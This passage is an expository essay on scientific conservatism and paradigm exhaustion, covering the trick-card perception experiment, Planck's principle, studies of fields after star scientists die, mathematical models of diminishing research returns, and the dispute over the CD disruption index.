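Psychologists, sociologists and economists have tried to measure reluctance to change more directly than case histories can, and Kuhn relied on one of their experiments.

### The trick playing cards

Bruner and Postman (1949), in *On the Perception of Incongruity*, showed 28 students at Harvard and Radcliffe five playing cards each through a tachistoscope, a device that displays a picture for a controlled fraction of a second. Between one and four of the five cards had the wrong colour for their suit, such as a red six of spades or a black four of hearts. Each card appeared three times for 10 milliseconds, three times for 30, and so on up to a full second. After each exposure the students reported what they had seen, and two correct answers in a row counted as recognition.

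The students needed 28 milliseconds on average to recognise a normal card and 114 to recognise a trick one. They had identified every normal card by 350 milliseconds, but at a full second they still got about one trick card in ten wrong. All but one of the 28 mistook a trick card for a normal one at least once, calling a red six of spades the six of hearts, for example. Half of them reported in-between colours for the red trick cards, such as purple or "rusty black". Sixteen became confused and for a while did worse than they had with normal cards at shorter exposures. One, shown a red spade for 300 milliseconds, said, "I'm not even sure now what a spade looks like! My God!"

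Students recognized trick cards much faster after seeing one. Those who had seen no cards before needed 360 milliseconds to recognize a trick card, and those who had seen only normal cards needed 420. The time fell to 230 after one trick card and 84 after two or three. These times seem inconsistent with the overall figure of 114 milliseconds. Everyone had to see a first trick card and nobody saw more than four, so the plain average can't be much below 190. The 114 is probably a median or something similar, and the fourfold gap between normal and trick cards is only a rough measure.

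Kuhn took the experiment as a model of scientific discovery. Scientists at first see what they expect, then sense that something is wrong, and finally adjust their categories until the anomaly becomes what they expect. He left open whether the experiment was a metaphor for discovery or involved the same mental process. The two are similar, but the experimenters knew what was on each card, while nobody in a scientific community knows the answer in advance. The students also worked alone, for seconds at a time, while scientists can repeat a measurement and argue with one another about it for years.

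The experiment is also weaker evidence about perception than it first seemed. Bruner and Postman could not get a company to print their cards, so they used poster paint, and their red came out slightly muddy. Twenty years later Kempen, Hermans and colleagues, in *The word-frequency effect and incongruity perception*, repeated the procedure with 28 students and properly coloured cards. They got the same results, except that students no longer reported in-between colours. Some of the original students who reported those colours may have been describing the paint accurately.

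Kempen and his colleagues also ran an experiment with nonsense syllables. When students had to name a flashed syllable, they needed to see it for about 27 milliseconds if they had seen it twice in training, and 11 if they had seen it 25 times. Other students heard a syllable and only had to say which of four flashes contained it. They needed about 7 milliseconds however often they had seen it in training. The researchers concluded that expectations affect what people answer but not what they see. They did not try this method on the playing cards, so applying the conclusion to the cards is an extrapolation.

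In *Playing Cards with Thomas Kuhn* (2011), John Horner and San Tung re-examined the card experiment. The entry *On the Perception of Incongruity* in FORRT's catalogue of replications lists their result as mixed and quotes their view that the findings are "inconsistent with an interpretation of resistance to incongruities". This doesn't weaken Kuhn's claim that scientists are slow to report anomalies, since a slow answer delays a discovery as much as slow perception does. But it is evidence against his bolder suggestion that scientists in different paradigms see different things.

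### Data that contradict a theory

The psychologists Clark Chinn and William Brewer argued in 1993 that people respond to data that contradict their theory in one of seven ways: they ignore the data, reject them, call them irrelevant to the theory, set them aside for later, reinterpret them, adjust the theory at its edges, or give it up. Kevin Dunbar, who sat in on the meetings of molecular biology laboratories in the 1990s, found that more than half of their results were unexpected. The biologists usually blamed the method first and took an unexpected result more seriously if it recurred.

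This behaviour is conservative, but it may also be good reasoning. Suppose a theory has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong on some point. If it is wrong, an experiment gives a surprising result 80 per cent of the time. If it is right, errors produce the same surprise 20 per cent of the time. One surprise raises the chance that the theory is wrong to 17 per cent, a second independent one raises it to 46 per cent, and a third to 77 per cent. With these numbers, a sensible biologist would suspect the equipment after one surprise and the theory after three. The calculation fails if all three experiments share a fault, which is one reason to ask another laboratory to repeat them.

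Doubt can still last too long. Korbinian Brodmann published a map of the regions of the brain's cortex in 1909. *The psychology of experimental psychologists* describes how critics questioned it for decades because they could not see the fine distinctions he had drawn. They complained that others could not reproduce his observations, which is normally a good reason for doubt, but neuroscientists still use the map.

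### Do new theories win because their opponents die?

Max Planck wrote in his autobiography that a new scientific truth gains acceptance because "its opponents eventually die" and the next generation grows up with it, not because it persuades its opponents. Kuhn quoted the remark, although he thought that most scientists eventually change their minds.

Taken literally, Planck's principle implies that new theories spread slowly. If careers last forty years, nobody converts, and every newcomer accepts the new theory, the theory's share of the field grows by 2.5 percentage points a year and reaches half after twenty years. Geologists adopted plate tectonics within a few years in the 1960s, so most of them must have changed their minds.

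A weaker version of the claim is only that older scientists convert less readily. David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested it in 1978 on the reception of Darwin's theory of evolution. According to Hektoen International, a journal of medical humanities, they followed the written opinions of 78 scientists from 1859 to 1869 and found that age had no influence on acceptance. Other accounts of the study say that those who rejected the theory were about ten years older than those who accepted it. These accounts conflict less than they seem to. If a quarter of the scientists rejected the theory, and ages within each camp had a standard deviation of 14 years, a ten-year gap would account for only about 9 per cent of the variation in who accepted it, so age would have been a poor predictor of a scientist's opinion.

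Older geologists, by contrast, accepted plate tectonics sooner than younger ones. One explanation is that accepting a disputed theory early can damage a scientist's reputation, and established scientists can take that risk more safely. Once the theory is respectable, accepting it carries little risk, and younger scientists catch up.

Younger researchers do seem more willing to use new ideas in ordinary work. In *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas*, Mikko Packalen and Jay Bhattacharya analyzed the text of nearly all biomedical articles published since 1946. According to BioEd Online (2015), their program recorded when each phrase of up to three words first appeared, which let them identify the papers that used recent phrases. Papers by younger researchers were more likely to build on new ideas, especially when a young first author worked with a more experienced last author, who in biomedicine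 usually runs the laboratory. But new phrases often name new techniques or molecules, which scientists can adopt without changing paradigm.

### What happens to a field when its star dies

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied whole fields instead of individual opinions. They began with 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at a median age of 61. For each paper that one of these scientists had recently published as head of a laboratory, an algorithm found the most similar papers by comparing titles, abstracts and keywords. Each group of similar papers, typically a few dozen, counted as a subfield, and there were 3,076 subfields in all. They compared these with 31,142 subfields of eminent scientists who were still alive, chosen so that the original papers came from the same journal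 and year and had similar numbers of authors and citations.

Activity in both groups peaked about two years before the death, or the matching date, and then fell, so the effects below are relative to fields that were also shrinking. After a star died, papers by former collaborators fell by 20.7 per cent, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 per cent. Total output rose by about 5 per cent, which is not firmly distinguishable from zero. The collaborators' decline fits earlier findings that co-authors of dead stars publish less. The rise among other scientists, a new finding, grew over the years after the death.

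| Papers by people who had not worked with the star | Change after the star's death |
|---|---|
| In the most-cited 1 per cent of their year | +38% |
| Next 4 per cent | +26% |
| Next 20 per cent | +13% |
| Least-cited half | about zero |
| Citing no earlier work in the subfield | +14% |
| Citing some earlier work in the subfield | about zero |

Most of the extra papers came from outsiders, not necessarily young, who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its central questions but brought in ideas from elsewhere, and they tended to cite more recent work.

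Very few of the stars had been in a position to keep outsiders out. Only three of the 452 sat on a panel that judged grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health in their last five years, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a leading figure in that person's own subfield. Outsiders' papers increased by about 13 per cent in the subfields of the more highly cited stars and 4 per cent in those of the others. Surviving collaborators may matter too, since outsiders' papers increased by 14 per cent where few or none of the star's collaborators sat on funding panels, and did not clearly increase where more of them did. The researchers treat these comparisons as correlations, because subfields with and without well-placed collaborators may differ in other ways.

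The study is good evidence of a barrier within normal science. The researchers chose biomedicine partly because they think it has worked within one settled framework since the rise of molecular biology. They also checked whether later papers cited the outsiders' work in place of earlier work, and found no radical break. Planck was talking about much larger changes than a new approach to yeast genetics. The design also can't show whether science as a whole gained, since the outsiders presumably left other subfields to enter these.

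### Reviewers and newcomers

Peer review might keep unorthodox work out more directly. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 105 studies, summarises Shu and Pan's (2023) study of 25 million papers published between 1960 and 2010. Shu and Pan used the papers' text to find those that depart from established paradigms. These papers spent longer in review, received fewer citations and became rarer over the period. They were also more likely to score as disruptive on the CD index, a citation measure that is high when later papers cite a work without citing its sources.

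A long review does not prove prejudice, because an unfamiliar argument takes longer to check. In 2022, Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues reported that among about 27,000 manuscripts sent to 49 journals, the most novel fifth were 6.5 percentage points more likely to be accepted than the least novel fifth. They measured novelty by how unusual a mix of journals each manuscript cited. But citing an unusual mix of journals is much less radical than proposing a new paradigm, and neither study could include the papers that people never wrote because they expected a rejection.

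The most recent evidence on newcomers is from physics. Wu and colleagues report that Liu and colleagues (2026) studied 647,000 papers published in the American Physical Society's journals between 1893 and 2020. Newcomers' papers were more disruptive than those of established physicists, but physics relied increasingly on its established elite, and average disruptiveness has fallen since the 1940s. Newcomers may score higher partly because they cite fewer earlier papers, and those who get into these journals are not typical beginners. The link between newcomers and disruption fits the pattern in biomedicine, where outsiders brought in ideas that insiders had not used.

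### Resistance and exhaustion

Conservatism could explain a slowdown only if it has become worse. If resistance had always suppressed a fifth of the best work, output would be a fifth lower every year but would still grow at the same rate. The inventory by Wu and colleagues includes signs of a change. In medicine, for example, a score for how new team members are to one another fell from 0.41 to 0.13 between 1980 and 2021, and teams with lower scores produced less disruptive work. The scientific workforce has also aged, and scientists' work tends to become less disruptive as they get older. But Cui and colleagues (2022) found that scientists who started in the 1990s were less disruptive than those who started in the 1960s even at the same career age, which ageing can't explain.

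Paradigm exhaustion, unlike resistance, would hold back even people who arrive with fresh ideas and face no opposition. Azoulay and his colleagues found that after star scientists died, outsiders took up the same central questions and wrote unusually influential papers. This shows that barriers keep good work out of a field, but it is weaker evidence against exhaustion than it seems, because the study ranked each paper against others from the same year. There is always a top 1 per cent, even in a year when nobody discovers much, so the rankings cannot show whether the best work of 2000 was worth as much as the best work of 1975.

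## Models in which a paradigm runs out of easy results

The idea of paradigm exhaustion rests on an old suspicion that easy discoveries come first. This suspicion has several mathematical forms, and a slowdown eventually ends in some of them but not in others.

### When each result costs more than the last

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher made the idea quantitative in *Scientific Progress* (1978). He held that first-rate results grow with the logarithm of effort. If *R* is all the effort a field has ever received, the number of first-rate results is

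*F* = *a* ln *R*,

where *a* is a constant. Each tenfold increase in total effort then brings the same number of results. If going from 1,000 researcher-years to 10,000 produced ten important discoveries, the next ten arrive only when the total reaches 100,000. Rescher also applied the law to information. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nicholas Rescher*, he thought that knowledge grows only as the logarithm of the available information, so exponential growth in information brings merely steady growth in knowledge.

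Rescher inferred his law from history. Scientific manpower and spending had long grown exponentially while major discoveries came at a fairly steady rate, a pattern that fits if total discoveries grow with the logarithm of total effort. Under this law, discovery slows once effort stops growing. If effort has been doubling every ten years, total past effort is about fourteen times the current year's. If the workforce then stays constant, the rate of discovery falls to half after 14 years and to a quarter after 43. Rescher expected something like this, since no society can increase its science budget forever. He did not expect science to end, because he thought every answer raises at least one new question.

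Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in the other direction, from the nature of research problems. *The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt 2015) argues that returns should be logarithmic in any area with many unrelated problems that people solve only once. Suppose that ten problems take about one researcher-year each, another ten take about ten each, another ten about a hundred each, and so on. Researchers who start with the easiest will have solved ten problems after 10 researcher-years, twenty after 110 and thirty after 1,110. Cotton-Barratt calls this a law only in the sense that Moore's law is one, as a good first approximation.

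Neither argument depends on paradigms. Rescher did find smaller cycles, in which a problem area yields good returns at first and then diminishing ones, until researchers open a new area or a new speciality splits off. But he mainly emphasized instruments. Once physicists have found what one generation of accelerator can reach, they need a more powerful and more expensive one. He compared this to an arms race against nature. Returns can therefore recover in one area after another while the cost of a major discovery keeps rising.

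The economist Bruno Frey's *Fruitful and Barren Developments in Economics* describes a similar pattern in five phases: a new idea, a flood of papers with falling returns, a revival of the original idea, another decline, and new directions. The revival resembles the rescue of Prout's hypothesis, since returns recover without anyone replacing the framework. Frey blamed the barren periods partly on the pressure to publish, which keeps people writing papers after the interesting ones are done.

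### How harder puzzles become a crisis

Falling returns alone do not produce Kuhn's cycle, which also needs a crisis. John Sterman, who builds computer simulations of social systems at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wanted to test whether the behaviour Kuhn attributed to scientists would produce a crisis. He reported a simulation in *The Growth of Knowledge* (Sterman 1982) and published it as a journal article in 1985.

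Sterman treated a paradigm as a metaphor that works well near home and badly further away. If someone proposes as a theory of human nature that man is a wolf, the first results are insights about packs and leaders, and the later ones include the prediction that people have fur. Masterman had thought that a paradigm can stretch only so far. Sterman made a weaker assumption, that there is always another puzzle to solve but each one is harder. In his equations, the average puzzle costs

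2 × (1 + *S*/400) researcher-years,

where *S* is the number already solved. The first puzzle costs two researcher-years and the 4,000th costs 22. Adding these costs up, *S* puzzles take 2*S* + *S*²/400 researcher-years, so in the long run solved puzzles grow with roughly the square root of effort.

The rest of the model concerns scientists' confidence in the paradigm, which runs from 0 (certain that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). Solving puzzles quickly raises confidence, and too many anomalies lower it. Confident scientists recruit others and stay on ordinary puzzles, while doubtful ones work on anomalies, write philosophy or leave. A puzzle becomes an anomaly when it has gone unsolved for too long, and the limit rises with confidence, from about four researcher-years of work at 0.5 to about 18 at 0.9 and 36 at 0.98.

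In the main run, five of the field's 500 scientists start with a confidence of 0.5 in the paradigm. They solve easy puzzles, confidence rises quickly, and within seventy years nearly everyone has joined. The next thirty years are the best. Around year 110 the number of anomalies starts to climb steeply, but confidence hardly moves for a while because convinced scientists resist evidence against the paradigm. As their confidence falls, they become less tolerant and start to see puzzles that hadn't worried them as anomalies. More of them stop solving puzzles to work on the anomalies, and confidence falls faster. Membership begins to decline about fifty years after confidence does. By year 280 fewer than one scientist in ten remains, and the paradigm has solved 5,270 puzzles.

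Sterman then changed one assumption at a time. When he kept the difficulty of puzzles constant, normal science went on forever without a crisis. When he stopped confidence from affecting what counts as an anomaly, the paradigm lasted only about 130 years and solved 31 per cent as many puzzles in total, and about a third fewer per year. He took this as support for Kuhn's view that stubbornness is useful, because scientists who doubt too early never explore a paradigm thoroughly.

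Sterman's model is good evidence that Kuhn's story is internally consistent, but it can't show that real puzzles get harder, because Sterman assumed they do. He acknowledged having no data on puzzles or confidence. He varied nearly every parameter, usually by a factor of two or more, and the paradigm's life cycle changed in length but kept its shape.

In Sterman's model, most of the fall in productivity also comes before the crisis, though he did not stress this. A rough calculation from his equations suggests that by year 110, when almost everyone still believes in the paradigm, a puzzle takes seven or eight times as much effort to solve as it did at the start. If real fields behave like this, a slowdown can be well under way in a field whose members report no crisis, and their confidence is a poor guide to how much more the paradigm can yield.

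Sterman's first model gave dissatisfied scientists a fixed alternative to join, but had no actual successor paradigms. Sterman and Wittenberg (1993), in *Self-Organization, Competition, and Succession in the Dynamics of Scientific Revolution*, a draft of an article they published in 1999, let new paradigms appear at random. People working on anomalies were most likely to create them, and people solving ordinary puzzles were least likely. Each new paradigm started with five members, neutral confidence and a randomly chosen explanatory power, which sets how slowly its puzzles get harder. In 57 runs of 2,000 simulated years, 350 of 1,026 new paradigms came to dominate.

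Explanatory power had almost no effect on which new paradigms succeeded. The fitted equation gives a new paradigm of average power an 89 per cent chance of success if it appears when confidence in the old one has dropped to 0.5 and no other newcomer is present. The chance falls to 65 per cent with one other newcomer and 5 per cent with two. Raising the paradigm's power from 200 to 800, the maximum, only increases the chance from 87 to 91 per cent. In one run, a paradigm beat a rival that had 13 per cent more power because the winner had started four years earlier.

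Power did affect how long the winning paradigms lasted, but timing mattered there too. Strong paradigms that emerged deep in a crisis often ended early, because many disillusioned scientists joined at once and used up the easy puzzles before anyone had worked out the foundations. Real scientists can surely judge a theory's promise better than the simulated ones can. Still, the model gives a reason not to assume that the paradigm that replaces an exhausted one must be richer than its competitors.

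### When researchers choose to move on

Sterman's scientists leave when they lose faith. In a model by the economists Yann Bramoullé and Gilles Saint-Paul, researchers leave because they can build a better reputation elsewhere. Bramoullé and Saint-Paul (2006), in *Research Cycles*, assume that each researcher divides a fixed amount of time between adding to existing fields and opening new ones. A paper in an existing field adds this much to its author's reputation:

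*v* = ω − β ln(*n*/*n*₀) + θ ln(*n*₁/*n*).

Here ω is the promise of the field, *n*₀ the number of papers it starts with, *n* the number so far and *n*₁ the number one period later. A larger β makes returns fall faster, and θ is the value of citations, which come only from later papers. A researcher who opens a field does not know its promise in advance, and produces only a fraction γ of a paper there in the time needed for one ordinary paper.

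In their simulation, a field's promise is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, β is 0.3, γ is 0.7, each field starts with two papers, and citations don't count. Opening a field is worth 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 on average. In a field with a promise of 0.8, the next paper is worth more than 0.35 until the field has about nine papers, after which researchers do better to open a new field. Nobody develops a field whose promise turns out to be below 0.35.

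Cycles appear when the fields that researchers open with one unit of time absorb more than one unit in the next period. With these values, they absorb about 2.3 units. After a wave of new fields, researchers therefore spend all their time exploiting existing fields and open no new ones until returns have fallen far enough. If new fields absorb less than one unit, the oscillations die out and researchers settle into a steady mixture of old and new work.

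Faster exhaustion can therefore eliminate the cycle. If β doubles to 0.6, the 2.3 units fall to 0.7, because fields that run out quickly never absorb enough work to stop people from opening new ones. A community can then keep exhausting its ideas without passing through distinct normal and revolutionary periods.

When cycles occur, they are irregular. Phases of invention in the simulation lasted between one and six periods, and the length of one cycle barely predicted the length of the next. Citations make cycles less likely, because they reward whoever opens a field that others will develop. But if researchers care enough about citations, they can create fads, in which people open new fields because they expect everyone else to value them.

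Bramoullé and Saint-Paul (2010) describe the published version of their model as a rigorous foundation for Kuhn's theory. That seems generous, because the researchers in it face no anomalies or crisis. They leave a field as soon as they have a better use for their time, much like the scientists Lakatos described leaving for "cheaper successes". They also abandon all older fields when new ones open, but only because Bramoullé and Saint-Paul assumed they would, partly to keep the mathematics manageable.

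The philosopher Rogier De Langhe stayed closer to Kuhn. De Langhe (2018), in *An Agent-Based Model of Thomas Kuhn's The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, points out that Kuhn described individual scientists and the overall pattern of science but admitted that he could not explain how one gives rise to the other. In an agent-based model, a computer follows many individuals who each obey simple rules. De Langhe gives his scientists two influences. A paradigm becomes more useful as more people adopt it, because they can specialise and build better tools, and less rewarding as the work done in it piles up. *A Unified Model of the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2014) combines the same two influences in a formula for the value of working on a theory:

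*U* = (*N* + 1)^α / (*C* + 1),

where *N* is the number of scientists now working on it, *C* the number of contributions so far, and α the strength of the benefit from working together. Starting a new theory always has a value of 1, and scientists choose at random in proportion to these values.

With α = 1.5, an arbitrary choice, and 100 scientists all working on one theory, the theory's value after one round is about 10, so each scientist has roughly a one in eleven chance of starting something new. If everyone stayed for ten rounds, the value would fall to about 1 and the chance would rise to a half. In the simulations, one theory after another comes to dominate and then fades, although no scientist plans this.

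All of these cycles depend on falling returns, but a cycle can arise without them. The physicist Stefan Bornholdt and colleagues simulated people who copy ideas from one another, occasionally have a new one, and never go back to an idea they have dropped. *Phase transitions in Paradigm models* (2013) reports that new paradigms repeatedly emerge suddenly and decline slowly. Nothing in the model gets harder, but people copy what is popular, and according to *Analytical approach to model of scientific revolutions* (2011) this is enough to make a community take up an idea faster than it drops one. In *The Underlying Social Dynamics of Paradigm Shifts* (2015), Rodriguez-Sickert, Cosmelli and colleagues also obtained both normal periods and sudden shifts by combining individual search, social influence and random experiment.

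Even if historians agreed that paradigms rise and fall as Kuhn said, it would still take evidence about research yields to show that paradigms run out of easy results.

### Researchers, ideas and the burden of knowledge

Economists who study growth have an equation for yields, although it has no paradigms in it. The idea production function makes the flow of new ideas depend on the number of researchers, *L*, and the stock of existing ideas, *A*:

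d*A*/d*t* = δ *L* *A*^φ,

where δ is a constant. Paul Romer's influential model of 1990 in effect set φ to 1, so that a fixed number of researchers could keep technology growing at the same percentage rate forever. *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation* recounts what happened next. Charles Jones pointed out in 1995 that the number of American scientists and engineers in research had risen from under 200,000 in 1950 to nearly a million in 1987. On Romer's assumption growth should have sped up enormously, and it had not.

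Jones therefore let φ be smaller than 1. If φ is between 0 and 1, old ideas still help researchers find new ones, but not enough to sustain the percentage growth rate. If φ is below 0, every idea makes the next one harder to find. Adding up the equation over time shows that ideas grow as cumulative effort to the power 1/(1 − φ). The power is 2 if φ is 0.5, 1 if φ is 0, and 0.5 if φ is −1. Sterman's puzzles also follow a power of 0.5 in the long run. This power, called the returns to research, is the number of times output doubles when cumulative effort doubles once. Forecasters of AI progress rely on it heavily.

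If φ is below 1, ideas can keep growing at a constant percentage rate as long as the number of researchers keeps growing. With φ at −1 and 4 per cent more researchers each year, ideas grow by 2 per cent a year. But a constant φ allows for no recoveries, so a paradigm shift would have to appear as a sudden jump in δ. Economists who fit one smooth curve through several decades will average out such jumps.

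A low φ can have several causes besides exhaustion. One is random search in which only improvements on the best existing idea count, as in Samuel Kortum's 1997 model. If every attempt is equally likely to be the best, the tenth attempt has a one in ten chance of setting a record and the thousandth a one in a thousand chance. The expected number of records is about 2.9 after ten attempts, 5.2 after a hundred and 7.5 after a thousand, so it grows roughly logarithmically, as in Rescher's account.

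Another cause is what the economist Benjamin Jones called the burden of knowledge. Newcomers must learn what others have found before they can add to it. As knowledge accumulates, they have to train for longer or specialise more narrowly, and narrow specialists need larger teams. He found all three trends among inventors, who were producing their first inventions later, switching fields less often and working in bigger teams. On this account, the remaining questions may be as rich as ever, but people take longer to reach them.

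Longer training cannot account for much on its own. Someone who starts research at 25 and retires at 65 has forty productive years, and starting at 30 removes only an eighth of them. A severalfold fall in productivity would have to come mainly from specialisation, through discoveries that are missed because no one person knows enough to see them. That loss is much harder to measure. People may also be starting later for other reasons, such as longer queues for jobs and grants.

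A new paradigm reduces how much students must learn only if it lets them skip the old one. After Lavoisier, chemists could stop learning about phlogiston. Physicists still learn Newton's mechanics before Einstein's, and if Weinberg is right that successful equations survive revolutions, each revolution in physics adds to what students must learn.

### What happens when paradigms follow one another

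None of these models has successive paradigms that become systematically richer or more expensive, yet the long-run pace of science depends on this more than on anything that happens inside a paradigm. A simple illustration with invented numbers shows how. Suppose that effort *x* within one paradigm improves performance by

*G* (1 − exp(−*x*/*E*)),

where *G* is everything the paradigm can offer and *E* sets how slowly it runs out. The first *E* researcher-years deliver 63 per cent of the gain, the next *E* 23 per cent and the third 9 per cent. Now let each new paradigm multiply the best attainable performance by *m* = 2 and require *k* = 4 times as much effort as the last. Performance starts at 1, and the yields are gains in performance per 1,000 researcher-years.

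| Paradigm | Best attainable performance | *E* (researcher-years) | Yield at the start | Yield after 3*E* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 4 | 4,000 | 0.50 | 0.025 |
| 3 | 8 | 16,000 | 0.25 | 0.012 |
| 4 | 16 | 64,000 | 0.125 | 0.006 |

If researchers switch after 3*E*, when they have obtained 95 per cent of the gain, each new paradigm raises the yield about tenfold. It still starts at only half its predecessor's initial yield.

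After *n* paradigms, performance is about *m*^*n*, while total effort *R* has grown in proportion to *k*^*n*. So *n* is about ln *R* / ln *k*, and performance grows as

*R*^(ln *m* / ln *k*).

With *m* = 2 and *k* = 4, the power is 0.5, the same as in an idea production function with φ = −1. Someone who plotted performance against effort over centuries would see a smooth decline in yield and might never notice the paradigms. If each paradigm instead added a fixed amount to performance, performance would grow with the logarithm of effort, as in Rescher's account.

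Paradigm exhaustion predicts that returns fall within a paradigm and recover after a shift. The fall is easy to confirm but is weak evidence, because the burden of knowledge and random search also predict it. The recovery is a better test, because random search does not predict it and the burden of knowledge predicts it only where the old learning becomes unnecessary. Rescher would expect a recovery after a new instrument whether or not the paradigm changed, so a good test has to separate the effects of new theories from those of new equipment.

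The exhaustion of individual fields does not necessarily slow science as a whole. Works in Progress' *Scientific slowdown is not inevitable* (2022) compares fields to musical genres: progressive rock produces less that is new than it did in the 1970s, but other genres have appeared since. If fields are at different stages, the young ones offset the old ones, and average productivity can stay level even though each paradigm becomes less productive over time. The average falls only if paradigm shifts become rarer, become smaller or take more resources.

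- Rarer: if researchers leave a paradigm after 5*E* instead of 3*E*, their average yield falls from 32 to 20 per cent of the starting yield.
- Smaller: if *m* falls from 2 to 1.5, the long-run power falls from 0.5 to 0.29.
- Costlier: if *k* rises from 4 to 8, the power falls to 0.33.

In the example, shifts already take so much effort that productivity falls from one paradigm to the next, since productivity holds up only if *k* is no greater than *m*. The Scholarly Kitchen's *What happens if science becomes a low yield activity* (2011), an opinion piece on a blog about academic publishing, claimed that each new paradigm is smaller and more specialised than the last, and cited the path from penicillin to niche cancer drugs. This claim is an impression rather than a measurement, and a specialised drug can look small because earlier drugs cured the most common diseases.

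"Rarer" paradigm shifts must mean fewer shifts per unit of effort, because effort uses up a paradigm. If the scientific workforce doubles while revolutions keep coming at the same interval, each paradigm absorbs 6*E* instead of 3*E*, and the average yield falls by almost half. Research productivity would then decline even though paradigm shifts were as frequent, as large and as easy to achieve as before.

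Progress can also slow because the number of researchers stops growing. In the example, a new paradigm arrives every twenty years if total effort doubles every ten. If the number of researchers then stays constant, the next paradigm takes 43 years and the one after it 173, with *m* and *k* unchanged.

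## Citation measures of disruptive research

In the preface to his 1962 book, Kuhn suggested detecting revolutions through shifts in the literature scientists cite in their footnotes, because scientists who adopt a new paradigm also change their minds about which earlier work matters. Citation databases now make it possible to look for such shifts across tens of millions of papers. The best-known measure is the CD index (for consolidation and disruption), which Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith introduced in 2017 to study patents. The study that made it famous found that average scores had fallen steeply since 1945, and researchers still disagree about how much of the fall is real.

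### How the index works

Take one paper, the focal paper, and collect all the later papers that cite it or cite any of the sources in its reference list. Let *a* be the number that cite only the focal paper, *b* the number that cite it and at least one of its sources, and *c* the number that cite only its sources. The score is

CD = (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b* + *c*).

Suppose ten later papers cite a focal paper, its sources, or both. Five cite only the focal paper, two cite it together with a source, and three cite only a source. The disruption score is (5 − 2)/10 = 0.3, which suggests that the focal paper has partly displaced the work it drew on. If the first five had each also cited a source, the score would be (0 − 7)/10 = −0.7, and the focal paper would count as consolidating. Most studies count citations over the five years after the focal paper's publication.

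Because *c* appears only in the denominator, a larger *c* pulls the score towards zero. If the focal paper also cites a popular statistical method, and 90 other papers cite that method but not the focal paper within five years, *c* rises from 3 to 93 and the score drops from 0.3 to 0.03, even though citations to the focal paper haven't changed. If a paper has no references, *b* and *c* are both zero, so it scores *a*/*a* = 1 as soon as one later paper cites it. Most of the dispute about the index stems from these properties of the formula.

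### The reported decline

In *Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time* (Nature, 2023), Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Funk applied the index to 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. The average score of papers fell between 1945 and 2010 in all four broad fields, and that of patents fell between 1980 and 2010 in all five technical categories. The declines ranged from 79 per cent for patents in computing and communications to 100 per cent for papers in the physical sciences. Papers in the social sciences had the highest average at the start, a little over 0.5, and ended at 0.04.

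Park's team also found that the number of works with high scores had stayed roughly constant while the literature grew many times larger. INSEAD, the business school where Park now works, says that breakthroughs still happen but make up a shrinking share of what scientists publish. Politicians and journalists mostly took away a simpler message. *Disruption eruption* (Curry and Waltman, 2026) reports that the Trump administration cited the study in a policy paper on American science.

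### Papers with no references

The main critique began with a plotting error. Park's team drew histograms of the scores with a version of a plotting program that left out the largest values without warning. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) redrew them in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* and found another 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with a score of exactly 1. The team's averages had already included these works.

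Most of the papers and patents with a disruption score of 1 had that score because the database listed no references for them. Holst and colleagues found that 78 per cent of the patents scoring 1 had no listed references in the public database that Park's team had used. Park's data on papers came from Web of Science, a commercial database, so Holst's team checked papers in an open one, SciSciNet, where the figure was 97 per cent. They then looked up the originals of 100 randomly chosen papers and 100 patents that supposedly had no references, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did have them.

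Such errors can produce a decline by themselves if they are more common in older records. Suppose a database has lost the references of 40 per cent of the papers from 1945 but only 3 per cent of those from 2010. If those papers score 1 and all others score zero, the average falls from 0.40 to 0.03, a drop of more than 90 per cent, even though science is just as disruptive as before. The real data are consistent with a similar effect. Papers scoring exactly 1 make up 4.3 per cent of the 22.5 million behind Park's curves, so they contribute about 0.043 to the overall average. Park's team later reported an average score of 0.040. If that figure covers the same papers, the rest average slightly less than zero.

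When Holst and colleagues removed the works scoring 1, the decline for papers almost disappeared and the decline for patents shrank substantially. They also added a yes-or-no variable to Park's statistical model for whether a paper had any listed references. In SciSciNet, this raised the share of variation in scores that the model explained from 15 to 95 per cent.

Nature published the critique on 12 August 2026, together with a reply from Park's team. The reply's arguments also appear in Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*. They reran the analysis with the critics' model on the original Web of Science data and still found that the disruptiveness of papers fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010. For patents, it fell by 0.155 between 1980 and 2010. The drop for papers is nearly as large as the gap between the average paper and the average paper by a Nobel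 prizewinner, which scores 0.131.

Park and colleagues also attacked the critics' data. Nearly a quarter of the works in the critics' SciSciNet sample have a disruption score of 1, against 4.3 per cent in Web of Science. One in five of the works they could match to another database was not research. They found at least 2.8 million editorials, obituaries, corrections and similar items, 1.5 million books and proceedings, 456 *For Dummies* guides and the *Captain Underpants* children's books. Such items rarely cite anything, and their share of the sample fell from 40 per cent in 1945 to 8 per cent in 2010, which could itself produce a falling average score.

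This is a strong objection to the SciSciNet results, but it doesn't apply to the 972,161 papers, which come from the Web of Science scores that Park's team had published. The check of 100 papers is also less conclusive than it looks, because the critics drew the papers from SciSciNet. Park and colleagues found 48 of the 100 in Web of Science, which had references for 45 of them, and their own study had excluded the other three. Neither check sampled the 972,161 papers, so the proportion that are errors is still unknown.

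Park and colleagues say they deliberately kept papers without references because some founding works have none. Their examples include the 1935 paper by Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen that introduced what physicists now call entanglement, and Dennis Gabor's 1948 paper on holography. But only two of the 100 patents that the critics looked up truly had no references, which suggests that such works make up a small minority of the top scorers.

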